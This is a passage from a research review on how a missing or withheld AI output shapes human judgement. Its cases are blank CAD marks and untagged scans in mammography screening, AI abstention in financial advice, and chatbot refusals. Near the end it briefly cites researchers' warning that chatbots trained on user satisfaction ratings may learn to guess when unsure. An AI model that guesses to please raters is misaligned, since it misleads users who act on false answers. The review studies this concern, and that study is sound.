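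The researchers therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and put no marks on 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the set with CAD and were told to study the films as usual before looking at the marks. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial's CAD sessions. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this result led them to recruit 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD.

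| Type of case | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, with marks | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

Six senior readers from the second group then reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their comments, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Four of those six were unmarked. Leaving them out gives the figures of 33% with CAD and 54% without.

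The difference is highly significant by the researchers' test, but it is based on five cancers. Sixteen of the 20 readers with CAD recalled the same unmarked cancer, and those 16 recalls make up about half of the group's correct decisions on the five. A different set of cancers could easily produce a larger or smaller difference.

### Silence or a more cautious group

Both groups judged the same cases, so the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the gap, but differences between the readers might. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. The others were radiographers and breast clinicians, whom the original trial classed as less qualified. If anything, this difference in qualifications should have favoured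 the group with CAD.

But the group without CAD recalled more women in every row of the table, including healthy women and women with correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the other group. These readers may have been generally more willing to recall women.

Odds, the number of recalls for each case not recalled, allow comparison between rows with very different recall rates. In the four rows other than unmarked cancers, the odds of recall were between 1.7 and 2.1 times as high without CAD as with it. For unmarked cancers they were 3.2 times as high, or 2.4 times excluding the probably invisible ones. If the groups' odds differed by a factor of 2 on every kind of case, that alone would lower the recall rate for this smaller set from 54% without CAD to 37% with it. Only the remaining 4 points, from 37% to 33%, would then be due to the missing marks. For all nine unmarked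 cancers, the same calculation attributes 9 points of a 25-point gap to the missing marks.

This estimate is rough, and the difference on correctly marked cancers could be due to chance. CAD could also have made readers more reluctant to recall anyone, marked or not. But the same readers performed about equally well with and without CAD in the original trial, which is evidence against that explanation.

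That trial also offers a fairer test of how the absence of marks affects readers, because every reader judged every case with and without CAD. A reader's two decisions differed in about 28% of cases. When readers had been unsure about a healthy woman without CAD, they tended to lean towards not recalling her when they used it. There was no such pattern for women with cancer. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of marks reassured readers, which helps when the woman is healthy.

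Some of this movement would have happened without CAD, because a reader who hesitates over a healthy woman on one occasion will often be surer on another. Researchers could estimate how much by taking the cases that readers were unsure about with CAD and checking whether the same readers were surer about them without it.

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects. In a later analysis of the trial, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, Alberdi's group found both gains and losses from CAD, depending on how good the reader was at finding cancers and how hard the case was.

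### A blank whose meaning had changed

A missing CAD mark is evidence against cancer, and readers can reasonably give it some weight. In the original trial, a third of all cases had cancer, but each set of 60 contained one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so the risk in an unmarked case was between 8% and 25%. Readers who had worked through these sets had good reason to relax a little when they saw no marks.

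In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer, a risk of 33%. The researchers did not tell the readers this, and they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers were used to so that the change would not be obvious. A reader who had learned exactly how likely an unmarked case was to have cancer in the trial would therefore have underestimated the risk in the new set.

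Readers seem not to have noticed. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

The study therefore tested what happens when a blank result becomes less reassuring and nobody announces the change. A hospital could cause the same problem by installing a new version of its software, or by replacing CAD with an AI that also shows nothing when it is unsure.

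### Whether people stop looking or explain away what they see

A missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. She might search less carefully and never notice the tumour, or she might notice something doubtful, see that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues think both happened. A notice that persuades people to search for longer would help only in the first case.

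Eye-tracking supports the first explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's output was falsely negative. Readers also looked at fewer places or for less time in these cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), which appears to describe the same study, advises radiologists to search fully and not to treat a missing prompt as a negative result. This advice is sensible but may not be enough. The hospital clinicians had confirmed that a deferral could mean either answer, but they still missed more treatments when they saw one.

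If the main problem is that people cut their search short, it should help to have them look at the scan before they see whether the software has marked anything. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tried this with people who had no medical training. In each session, participants judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had an artificially inserted cancer. Of those 100, the software marked the cancer on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and marked nothing on 20.

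People missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared together with the image, and 21% when they had to answer without the marks before seeing them and answering again. But the improvement came from the wrongly marked cancers. Answering first without the marks made no detectable difference on unmarked ones (p = 0.14). Letting people choose whether to see the marks did not clearly change how many unmarked cancers they missed either (p = 0.09), and they asked for the marks on only about a third of the images.

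This may mean that a missing mark mainly changes people's judgement. Participants might have answered "cancer" at first and withdrawn it when no mark appeared. Or they might have searched carelessly the first time because they expected the software to catch anything they missed. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image on a first look when CAD was to follow. Kunar's experiment recorded both answers, so counting how often people withdrew a correct first answer on an unmarked cancer would help to decide between these explanations. The paper compares only the time each answer took, about 1.3 seconds for the first and half a second for the second.

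In both this experiment and the one with professional readers, people missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing than when it marked the wrong spot. This does not prove that having no mark misleads people more than having a wrong one. Kunar's participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, so someone who mistook the wrongly marked spot for a cancer got credit for finding the real one, even if she never noticed it. The professional readers' recall decisions have the same weakness.

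### A blank screen against a stated negative

If silence can mislead, a designer might want the AI to report on every scan, including those where it found nothing. Patterson and Kunar (2024) compared the two designs in *The message matters*. Their AI placed a message beside the mammogram and drew nothing on the image.

| Experiment | Message when the AI suspected cancer | Message otherwise | Participants |
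|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None | 39 |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None | 39 |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 38 |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 36 |

The participants, recruited through a university panel, had no expertise in mammography. They practised until they could recognise a cancer in at least 70% of trials and then judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Participants knew that cancers would be rare and that the AI would sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

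Given these numbers, a flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer and an unflagged image had a 5% chance. The 5% applied whether the screen was blank or displayed "Cancer Absent", so a rational reader who knew the rates would have treated the two displays alike.

Across the four experiments, people missed more of the cancers that the AI had not flagged than of those it had. This gap was larger in the experiments where every image carried a message, and people also missed more cancers overall in those experiments (p = 0.007). The false-alarm rate was practically the same (p = 0.96), so the additional misses were not offset by fewer false alarms.

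Patterson and Kunar predicted that people would search more thoroughly when they saw no recommendation. Their results point at least partly to a change in judgement. On unflagged images, people demanded more evidence before reporting a cancer when the AI gave an explicit negative result than when it showed nothing. The researchers recorded response times, which could show whether people also searched for longer, but in the paper they analyse only errors.

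In Experiment 2, however, people missed more of the cancers that the AI had flagged as likely than of those it had left blank, the reverse of what happens when people over-rely on an AI. The researchers considered whether the word "likely" made people second-guess the AI, but it did not have this effect in Experiment 4. The images were the same in all the experiments, and the researchers have no explanation for the result.

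The reversal affects the main conclusion because the result for blank screens combines Experiments 1 and 2. The gap is the miss rate on unflagged cancers minus the miss rate on flagged ones. If people miss more flagged cancers, the gap shrinks even if they find no more of the unflagged ones. So some of the apparent advantage of a blank screen could come from whatever went wrong in Experiment 2.

Comparing Experiments 1 and 3 avoids this problem, since both used "Cancer Present" and differed only in whether the screen was blank or displayed "Cancer Absent" on the other images. People missed the fewest cancers overall in Experiment 1, and the researchers recommend testing its design in clinics. But the paper shows the miss rates only in a graph, and it does not separately test whether people missed fewer unflagged cancers in Experiment 1 than in Experiment 3. Each person saw only 10 unflagged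 cancers, so each miss changes that person's miss rate by 10 percentage points.

None of the four experiments included people who worked without an AI, which the researchers list as a gap for future work. It is therefore unclear, as in the wildlife experiment, whether the blank screen made people miss more cancers or the AI's message only helped them find the cancers it flagged.

Kunar does not fill this gap, because its "no CAD" trials are unmarked cancers in sessions where people were using CAD, so they do not show how many cancers the same people would miss without it. (The miss rates were 6% for correctly marked cancers and 29% overall when marks appeared with the image, which implies that people missed at least 40% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked or marked wrongly.) Both papers cite earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which people missed more of the cancers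 that the software failed to mark than they did when they had no software. This is the best laboratory evidence that a missing mark does harm, although the marks in those experiments were drawn on the image and may have pulled attention away from the rest of it in a way that a message at the side does not.

When an AI has found nothing suspicious, a blank screen is therefore probably safer than the words "Cancer Absent". An uncertain result is different, because in all of these experiments the software showed nothing when it had not found a cancer, and a missing mark or message meant that cancer was less likely. None of them tested the notice that matters most here, one telling readers that the AI could not reach a result.

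### German screening, where a missing tag should raise suspicion

An AI in the German screening programme left many scans undecided. The PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scan, and each could choose an ordinary viewer or one with AI.

The AI sorted the scans into three groups. It tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. It classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but the viewer did not show this at first. If the radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The remaining 42% or so had neither a tag nor an alert.

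The radiologist saw no label marking scans on which the AI was unsure. If a scan had no tag, she could infer that the AI had not cleared it, but she could not tell whether it was unclassified or highly suspicious until she had given her own opinion. Her training covered what the tag and the alert meant.

A missing tag indicated a higher risk of cancer. In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, screening found cancer in 15.7 of every 1,000 women whose scans had no tag, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 for scans tagged normal and 6.4 per 1,000 for the whole group. A radiologist who saw no tag should have more than doubled her estimate of the risk, whereas a missing CAD mark should have lowered it. If she had used CAD for years and still found an unmarked scan reassuring, she would draw the wrong conclusion whenever the tag was missing.

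The alerts show how much radiologists could miss before they received any warning. The AI classed 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious, and radiologists had first judged 2,233 of these unsuspicious before they saw the alert. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in that group. It is impossible to know how many of the 2,233 scans they would have judged differently if the viewer had shown the AI's suspicion, or its uncertainty about other scans, from the start.

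### What reading times and recalls can show

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan with the tag and 67 seconds on one without it. These times can't show the tag's effect, because the untagged scans were probably harder and there are no times from radiologists working without the AI.

The viewer's design also affected reading times. To speed up reading, it could list only the tagged scans so that radiologists could read them in a row. Radiologists spent the longest on the highly suspicious scans, a median of 99 seconds, but some of that time was presumably spent responding to the alert.

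Recall rates allow a better comparison. The AI also classified the scans in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, but the ordinary viewer did not display the results. Similar scans can therefore be compared with and without the tag displayed. Eisemann and colleagues give no separate recall rate for unclassified scans, but subtracting the tagged scans from their totals gives a rate for all untagged scans, including the highly suspicious ones.

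| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as normal: women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Classified as normal: cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Not classified as normal: women recalled per 1,000 | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Not classified as normal: cancers found per 1,000 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose scans the AI had cleared, and found fewer cancers among them. The researchers suggest that the tag may help to reduce unnecessary recalls by making radiologists less likely to recall these women, but the recall figures don't support that. Over-reliance on the tag could explain the lower number of cancers found, but so could chance, since the comparison involves only 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the other.

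Women whose scans were not classified as normal had a clearly higher recall rate in the AI group. A sensible reader would recall more women on seeing that the "normal" tag was missing, and recalls after an accepted alert account for only about 5 of the 22 extra recalls per 1,000.

Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tag, because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. By then they had seen in the list that the remaining scans had no tag, so they read part of the control group knowing something of the AI's opinion. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

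These choices had a large effect on the results. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for the AI's classification and for which radiologists had read each scan, the rates were 37.4 and 38.3, respectively. The higher recall rate among untagged scans might also disappear after adjustment, but the researchers have not published adjusted rates for each category.

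### Swedish screening, where every scan has a score

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of choice by assigning women to its two groups at random. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that every scan in the AI group came with a risk score from 1 to 10, shown both in the worklist and beside the image. Scans scored 8 to 10 could also have marks on suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after first looking at the scan without them. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10.

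Radiologists therefore nearly always knew why a scan had no marks. A score between 1 and 7 meant that the AI had rated the scan low risk, so the absence of marks was closer to the "Cancer Absent" message than to a blank screen. The AI had no category for uncertain cases. It failed to produce a score for 306 of the 39,996 women in the first report, and their scans went through ordinary double reading.

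| Risk score | Women screened | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists recalled 14.5% of women with a score of 10 and 1.2% of women with lower scores. About a quarter of the recalls in the lower-score group were because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, so radiologists did not rely on a low score alone. But the recall rates, like the German reading times, can't show how much the score influenced radiologists, because scans with high scores look more suspicious whether or not anyone sees the score.

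Lång and colleagues hoped that the scores would influence radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. The same tendency hurt readers' performance when CAD left a cancer unmarked, but here the designers meant to use it to advantage. Relying on it is reasonable if the scores are accurate, since only 6 of the 30,464 women with low scores were found to have cancer at screening. That count excludes any cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

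Doctors often diagnose such cancers before the next screening, as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

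Showing radiologists a low score for most scans therefore did not lead to more missed cancers overall. The low scores could still have made them miss more cancers in those scans if the AI helped them catch even more in high-scoring ones. The trial also changed several things at once. Radiologists in the AI group had the scores and the marks, usually read alone, and had instructions to recall almost every woman in the riskiest 1%. The first report did not measure reading times. Its estimate that the AI saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work assumes that radiologists read 50 scans an hour, whatever the score.

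The trial may still show how seeing the AI's scores affects radiologists. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is running the same AI on the control group's scans to compare radiologists' performance on scans with similar scores. No results seem to have appeared. The most useful comparison would be between the only radiologist to read a low-scoring scan in the AI group and the first radiologist to read one in the control group. Neither would have had marks or a colleague's opinion to go on, and only the radiologist in the AI group would have seen the score. But the control radiologist would have known that a colleague was going to check her work, which might have made her less careful or more willing to clear a doubtful scan.

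That would measure the effect of a stated low risk, but not the effect of a notice that the AI is unsure. To measure the notice's effect, a programme like the German one could display "the AI was unsure" on a random half of its unclassified scans and show nothing on the other half. The two halves would be equally hard on average, so any difference in reading time, recalls or cancers found would be due to the notice. The AI group in the German study contained about 100,000 unclassified scans, which would give about 50,000 in each half.

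## How missing advice changes trust in later advice

A missing recommendation can change what people think of the AI as well as the case. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases, and its designers withhold its answers on the least certain fifth, where it is right only half the time. The remaining answers are right 87.5% of the time, so someone who knows this should trust them more than they would if the AI answered every case. But someone who knows only that the AI gives no answer on one case in five could just as reasonably conclude that it is a weak system. Participants in two experiments from 2026 seem to have drawn neither conclusion, since they found the answers of an AI that abstained about as credible as those of one that always answered. In one of the experiments, though, abstention still affected how often some participants followed the AI's advice.

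### Eight financial decisions

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people from Prolific to make eight financial decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had four or five options, two good and the rest clearly worse. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

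On the first two decisions, the AI confirmed good choices and recommended a good option to anyone who had chosen badly. The researchers then picked two of decisions 3 to 6 at random for each person. One group saw "No advice available" on those two. The other group, whose AI always advised, saw a recommendation to switch to a good option, even if they had already chosen the other good one. On decisions 7 and 8, the AI advised everyone in both groups to switch to a good option, and the researchers counted how many did.

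People in the abstaining group had read that their AI would give advice only when it would be "highly valuable". But the researchers withheld advice at random, and all the advice in both groups was sound, so better advice can't explain any difference between the groups on the last two decisions.

Before the first decision, participants rated how well three statements described them, such as "I know how to make complex financial decisions". The researchers classed the 115 people with the highest scores as experts. Unlike the self-efficacy ratings in the experiment with distorted pictures, these ratings can't reflect how the task went. But the experts differed from the others mainly in confidence. Their first choices on decisions 1 and 2 were good about 79% of the time, compared with 74% for everyone else. When the researchers used actual accuracy instead of self-ratings, accuracy made no detectable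 difference to how people responded to abstention.

| Decisions 7 and 8 | Experts, AI always advised | Experts, AI sometimes abstained | Others, AI always advised | Others, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Good choice before the advice | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Good choice after the advice | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Confidence in the advice (0 to 100) | 78 | 76 | 69 | 65 |
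| Confidence in own first choice (0 to 100) | 70 | 69 | 47 | 47 |

When the AI had sometimes abstained, acceptance was 15.1 points higher among experts and 5.3 points lower among non-experts. The difference between these effects is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among non-experts is not. The rise among experts is borderline on its own, since the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 without statistical adjustments and about 0.04 with them.

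Across the whole sample, the two effects cancelled out, and both groups accepted about 64% of the advice. A company that tested an abstaining AI on all its staff and looked only at the average would therefore have seen no effect.

The experts with the abstaining AI also made more good final choices, 87% compared with 78%. But they were already 6 points ahead before they saw the advice, so at most a third of the 9-point lead came from how they used the advice.

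The two groups may also have become less comparable after exclusions. The researchers recruited 600 people and excluded those who failed checks of their attention or their understanding of how their AI gave advice. That left 242 people in the abstaining group and 213 in the other. If each group started with about 300, the researchers excluded 19% of one and 29% of the other. The remaining participants were similar in self-rated expertise, confidence and early accuracy, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out other differences.

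### Why experts' acceptance fell when the AI always advised

The abstaining AI seems to have preserved experts' willingness to take advice rather than increased it. The comparison over time covers only decisions on which an expert's first choice was bad. In the abstaining group, experts accepted the advice on 60.6% of these decisions before the two groups' treatment diverged and 67.2% afterwards. In the other group, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4%.

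Most of the gap therefore comes from experts whose AI always advised, who became less likely to accept its advice. The percentages imply that they accepted it on 17 of 30 such decisions before and 24 of 58 after, a fall that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people tire of comparing each recommendation with their own view. They cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using an AI's results because weighing them took too much effort.

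But on two decisions, the always-advising AI recommended a switch even to people who had already chosen well, which the abstaining AI never did before decision 7. Experts' first choices were good about three quarters of the time, so a typical expert was advised against a good choice once or twice. People who are sure of their financial knowledge might well stop listening to an adviser that objects to good choices.

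The researchers tested whether disagreement made experts less willing to accept the AI's advice and found no sign that it did. Among experts whose AI always advised, acceptance fell further for those who had seen fewer disagreements. But this test is weak because everyone in the group received the same two planned recommendations to switch, so the number of disagreements varied mainly with how many bad choices people made elsewhere and the AI corrected. Experts who saw few disagreements usually chose well, so they were the most likely to have had a good choice contradicted. The result is therefore also what we would expect if contradicting good choices makes experts less willing to accept advice.

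Experts whose AI always advised ended up no less confident in its advice, which is some evidence against this explanation too. A third group whose AI advised on every decision but always confirmed good choices could settle the matter. If experts in that group kept accepting advice, the problem would be the objections and not the amount of advice.

### Mental burden explains only a small part

After the last decision, participants rated how mentally demanding the AI had been on a scale from 1 to 5, using three statements that included "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI". Experts' ratings averaged 2.64 for the AI that always advised and 2.14 for the one that abstained. The other participants' ratings averaged 2.81 in both groups. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who rely on advice get no relief when it is missing, because they then face an unfamiliar decision alone.

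The researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounts for about 2.3 points of the 15-point rise among experts, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 6.2. That leaves most of the rise unexplained, although they say burden accounts for the different reactions of experts and others. In their statistical model, abstention had almost no remaining effect once burden was included, but the model assumed that any such effect was the same for both groups. Because the experts' gain and the others' loss cancel out, the estimate of a shared effect would be near zero whatever the true cause.

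Even the 2.3 points may not reflect cause and effect. People rated the burden after deciding whether to accept the advice, and those who kept rejecting it may have remembered the AI as harder work.

Rarer advice may also have seemed more valuable, especially as the group whose AI could abstain was told that any advice they received was "high-confidence, high-value input". Yet both experts and others in this group were slightly less confident in the advice than those who always received it, though the difference could be due to chance. Abstention also had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their own first choices. If experts did accept more of the advice, they did so without reporting more trust in the AI or less in themselves.

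### What people did when no advice came

The researchers did not report separate results for the decisions without advice, but these can be estimated from their tables, which combine decisions 3 to 6. The abstaining group received no advice on half of those decisions.

Knowing that advice might not come did not make people work harder on their first choice. Both groups took an average of 52 seconds, and people chose well 73% of the time in the group whose AI could abstain and 72% in the other.

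After seeing the AI's response, the abstaining group took an average of 23 seconds to confirm or change their choice, compared with 43 seconds in the other group. If the abstaining group also took 43 seconds when they received advice, they took only about 3 seconds when they did not. Their final choices were good 83% of the time, compared with 91% in the other group. If they did as well with advice as they had on the first two decisions (92%), their choices without it were good about 74% of the time, nearly the same as their first choices. It seems that people who read "No advice available" did not reconsider their choice.

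This was a reasonable response to what the participants had read. If an AI gives advice only when it would be highly valuable, and it gives none after seeing your choice, your choice is probably fine. In this experiment, however, the advice was missing at random, so about a quarter of those choices were bad. The favourable description of the AI may therefore have led participants to take a missing recommendation as a sign that their choice was fine.

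Participants saw the deferral notice only after choosing, so the experiment can't show whether such a notice makes people concentrate when they first look at a case, as Bondi and colleagues proposed for the wildlife photographs. It does suggest that a notice shown after people choose, and explained as it was here, doesn't prompt them to look again.

No one in the experiment encountered missing advice without an explanation. The researchers had tested versions of the instructions on 360 other people until readers found them clear and credible, and participants knew the exact words they would see when advice was missing. Wolczynski and colleagues expect that people would take missing advice as a sign of failure or incompetence if it were unexplained, but they did not test this.

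### Refusals, true answers and false answers from a chatbot

In the financial experiment, all the advice was good, so people could not compare a missing answer with a wrong one. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, made that comparison with a chatbot. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance. The chatbot refused to answer zero, two or four of them. Half of its answers were true, and the researchers had made the other half false.

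The chatbot refused by saying "I am unable to answer that question". For some participants, it added either that it could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. This made five groups of about 120 people, who rated every response for satisfaction and every true or false answer for accuracy, both from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 responses | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Perceived accuracy: true answers | Perceived accuracy: false answers |
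|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, reason given | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, reason given | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants were much less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. These ratings don't quite support Nahar and colleagues' conclusion that users may prefer an incorrect answer to none, because participants did not know which answers were false. On average, they rated the false answers near the middle of the accuracy scale, so they were comparing a refusal with an answer that might well be true. They were also asked how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", which almost guarantees a low score for a response that contains no answer.

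Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when people received two refusals, but by only 0.18 when they received four, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The reasons may have become less satisfying when repeated, since people who received four refusals saw each of the two reasons twice. The researchers could check this by comparing ratings of the first two refusals in the four-refusal group with ratings in the two-refusal group. If the ratings were similar, repetition would be the likely cause.

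Two refusals lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses from 3.38 to 3.21, even though they came with reasons. Two responses scoring 1.91 would cause this drop by themselves, so there is no sign that the refusals lowered satisfaction with the other answers.

### Whether refusing made the other answers more credible

People showed no sign of believing a chatbot's answers more readily when it refused other questions, even though refusing might make it seem careful. They rated true answers from a refusing chatbot slightly less accurate, if anything, than those from a chatbot that never refused, and they rated false answers about the same. Refusals also made no detectable difference to how confident the chatbot's other answers seemed.

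Refusals did not lower participants' opinion of the chatbot either. At the end, the five groups gave it similar ratings for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar result for software that sorts items into categories. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary of that study, people found a system that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

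People in the chatbot experiment were right not to trust the refusing versions more. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions regardless of difficulty, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The financial experiment also withheld advice at random. Both experiments show that abstaining does not by itself make an AI seem more credible, even when people have read that its advice is selective. Neither shows what people would conclude after using a system whose remaining answers were better. The chatbot participants could tell true answers from false ones to some extent, so they might have noticed an improvement.

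People again differed in ways the average did not show. Before the task, participants answered questions about their need for closure, which is how much they dislike uncertainty and want definite answers. Those with a high need for closure rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, which made them more vulnerable to a chatbot that guesses.

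Nahar and colleagues say they could not test whether a refusal affected people's view of the next answer, because they showed the questions in random order. But random order should make this easier to test. If the survey software recorded the order, they could compare people's views of answers that followed a refusal with their views of answers that did not.

### Users who took "I don't know" as a sign of honesty

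People using a real system sometimes took its abstentions as evidence that its other answers were sound. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied AVA, an assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports and links its claims to particular pages. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA responds "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests another way to ask.

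The researchers interviewed 20 users, including lecturers, analysts and charity workers. Most welcomed AVA's "I don't know" responses. One said, "It does not fabricate, that's the credibility of AVA". Another called "I don't know" half of the answer he was looking for, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Others treated it as a prompt to rephrase their question.

Some users disagreed. One found the phrase "so rude" and wanted AVA to suggest what he might have meant. Another saw only a limitation and warned that if AVA kept responding this way, "I'm just going to go and use Google".

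These users had better reason than the participants in the chatbot experiment to read abstention as caution. AVA's designers had tied abstention to a check of whether the reports supported the answer, and a false claim could embarrass people writing policy documents. The experiment's participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a false answer.

AVA's abstentions don't show that it never fabricates, because a system can admit it doesn't know some answers and invent others. The interviewees also had other reasons to trust it. Seventeen of the 20 gave the page links the highest score for usefulness, and many had relied on World Bank reports for years. The interviews can't show how much abstention added to their trust.

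How often a system abstains probably also affects trust. When AVA's library held about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate stayed below 10%. Karnatak and colleagues think users came to see abstention as caution once it was rare. That is plausible, but the researchers did not interview the same people before and after the change, and AVA also became more useful in other ways. In the chatbot experiment, people rated the system about equally whether it refused 11% or 22% of questions. Abstention may reduce trust only at rates closer to AVA's early ones.

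The interviewees volunteered, and people who had given up on AVA were less likely to do so. About 73% of users tried it for only one session. Some may have left after an "I don't know", and their views are largely missing from the interviews.

### What ratings and interviews can show about decisions

Satisfaction ratings can help predict whether people will keep using a system. This matters because a cautious AI can't protect people who have switched to a less cautious one. The ratings may also influence how developers build the next system. Nahar and colleagues warn that chatbots trained on users' ratings may learn to guess when they are unsure.

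Satisfaction ratings don't show whether people make better decisions. Someone who is refused an answer to a medical question may look it up elsewhere, whereas someone who gets a plausible false answer may act on it without checking. The second person would probably be more satisfied. Papenmeier and colleagues found that suggested labels on ambiguous items can sway people towards wrong decisions without their noticing, and people who don't notice have no reason to be dissatisfied.

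People's general views on abstention are also a poor guide to how they react to it. The chatbot participants gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, yet they rated their satisfaction with most of the refusals they met close to the minimum. (The paper lists this statement as reverse-coded, but the average makes sense only as agreement.) In the financial experiment, by contrast, experts with the abstaining AI accepted more advice without reporting more confidence in it, so a survey about trust would have missed the change.

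Interviews can reveal interpretations of a missing answer that a designer might not have thought of. AVA's users described at least four: they took it as a sign of honesty, a gap in the evidence, a badly worded question or a weak system. Each interpretation would lead to a different next step. Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common each interpretation is or whether people act on it. AVA's usage records could, if the researchers counted how often users responded to an "I don't know" by rephrasing the question or leaving, and how often they came back.

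Acceptance of advice is closer to a real decision, but every recommendation in the financial experiment was sound, so accepting one could never do harm. In roughly two thirds of cases across the last two decisions, people had already chosen well, so switching could not help them either. If some of the later advice had been wrong, the experts who were still willing to accept it might have made more mistakes than those who had stopped listening. An experiment that mixed good and bad advice after the abstentions would show whether people had become better at using the AI's advice or only more inclined to follow it.
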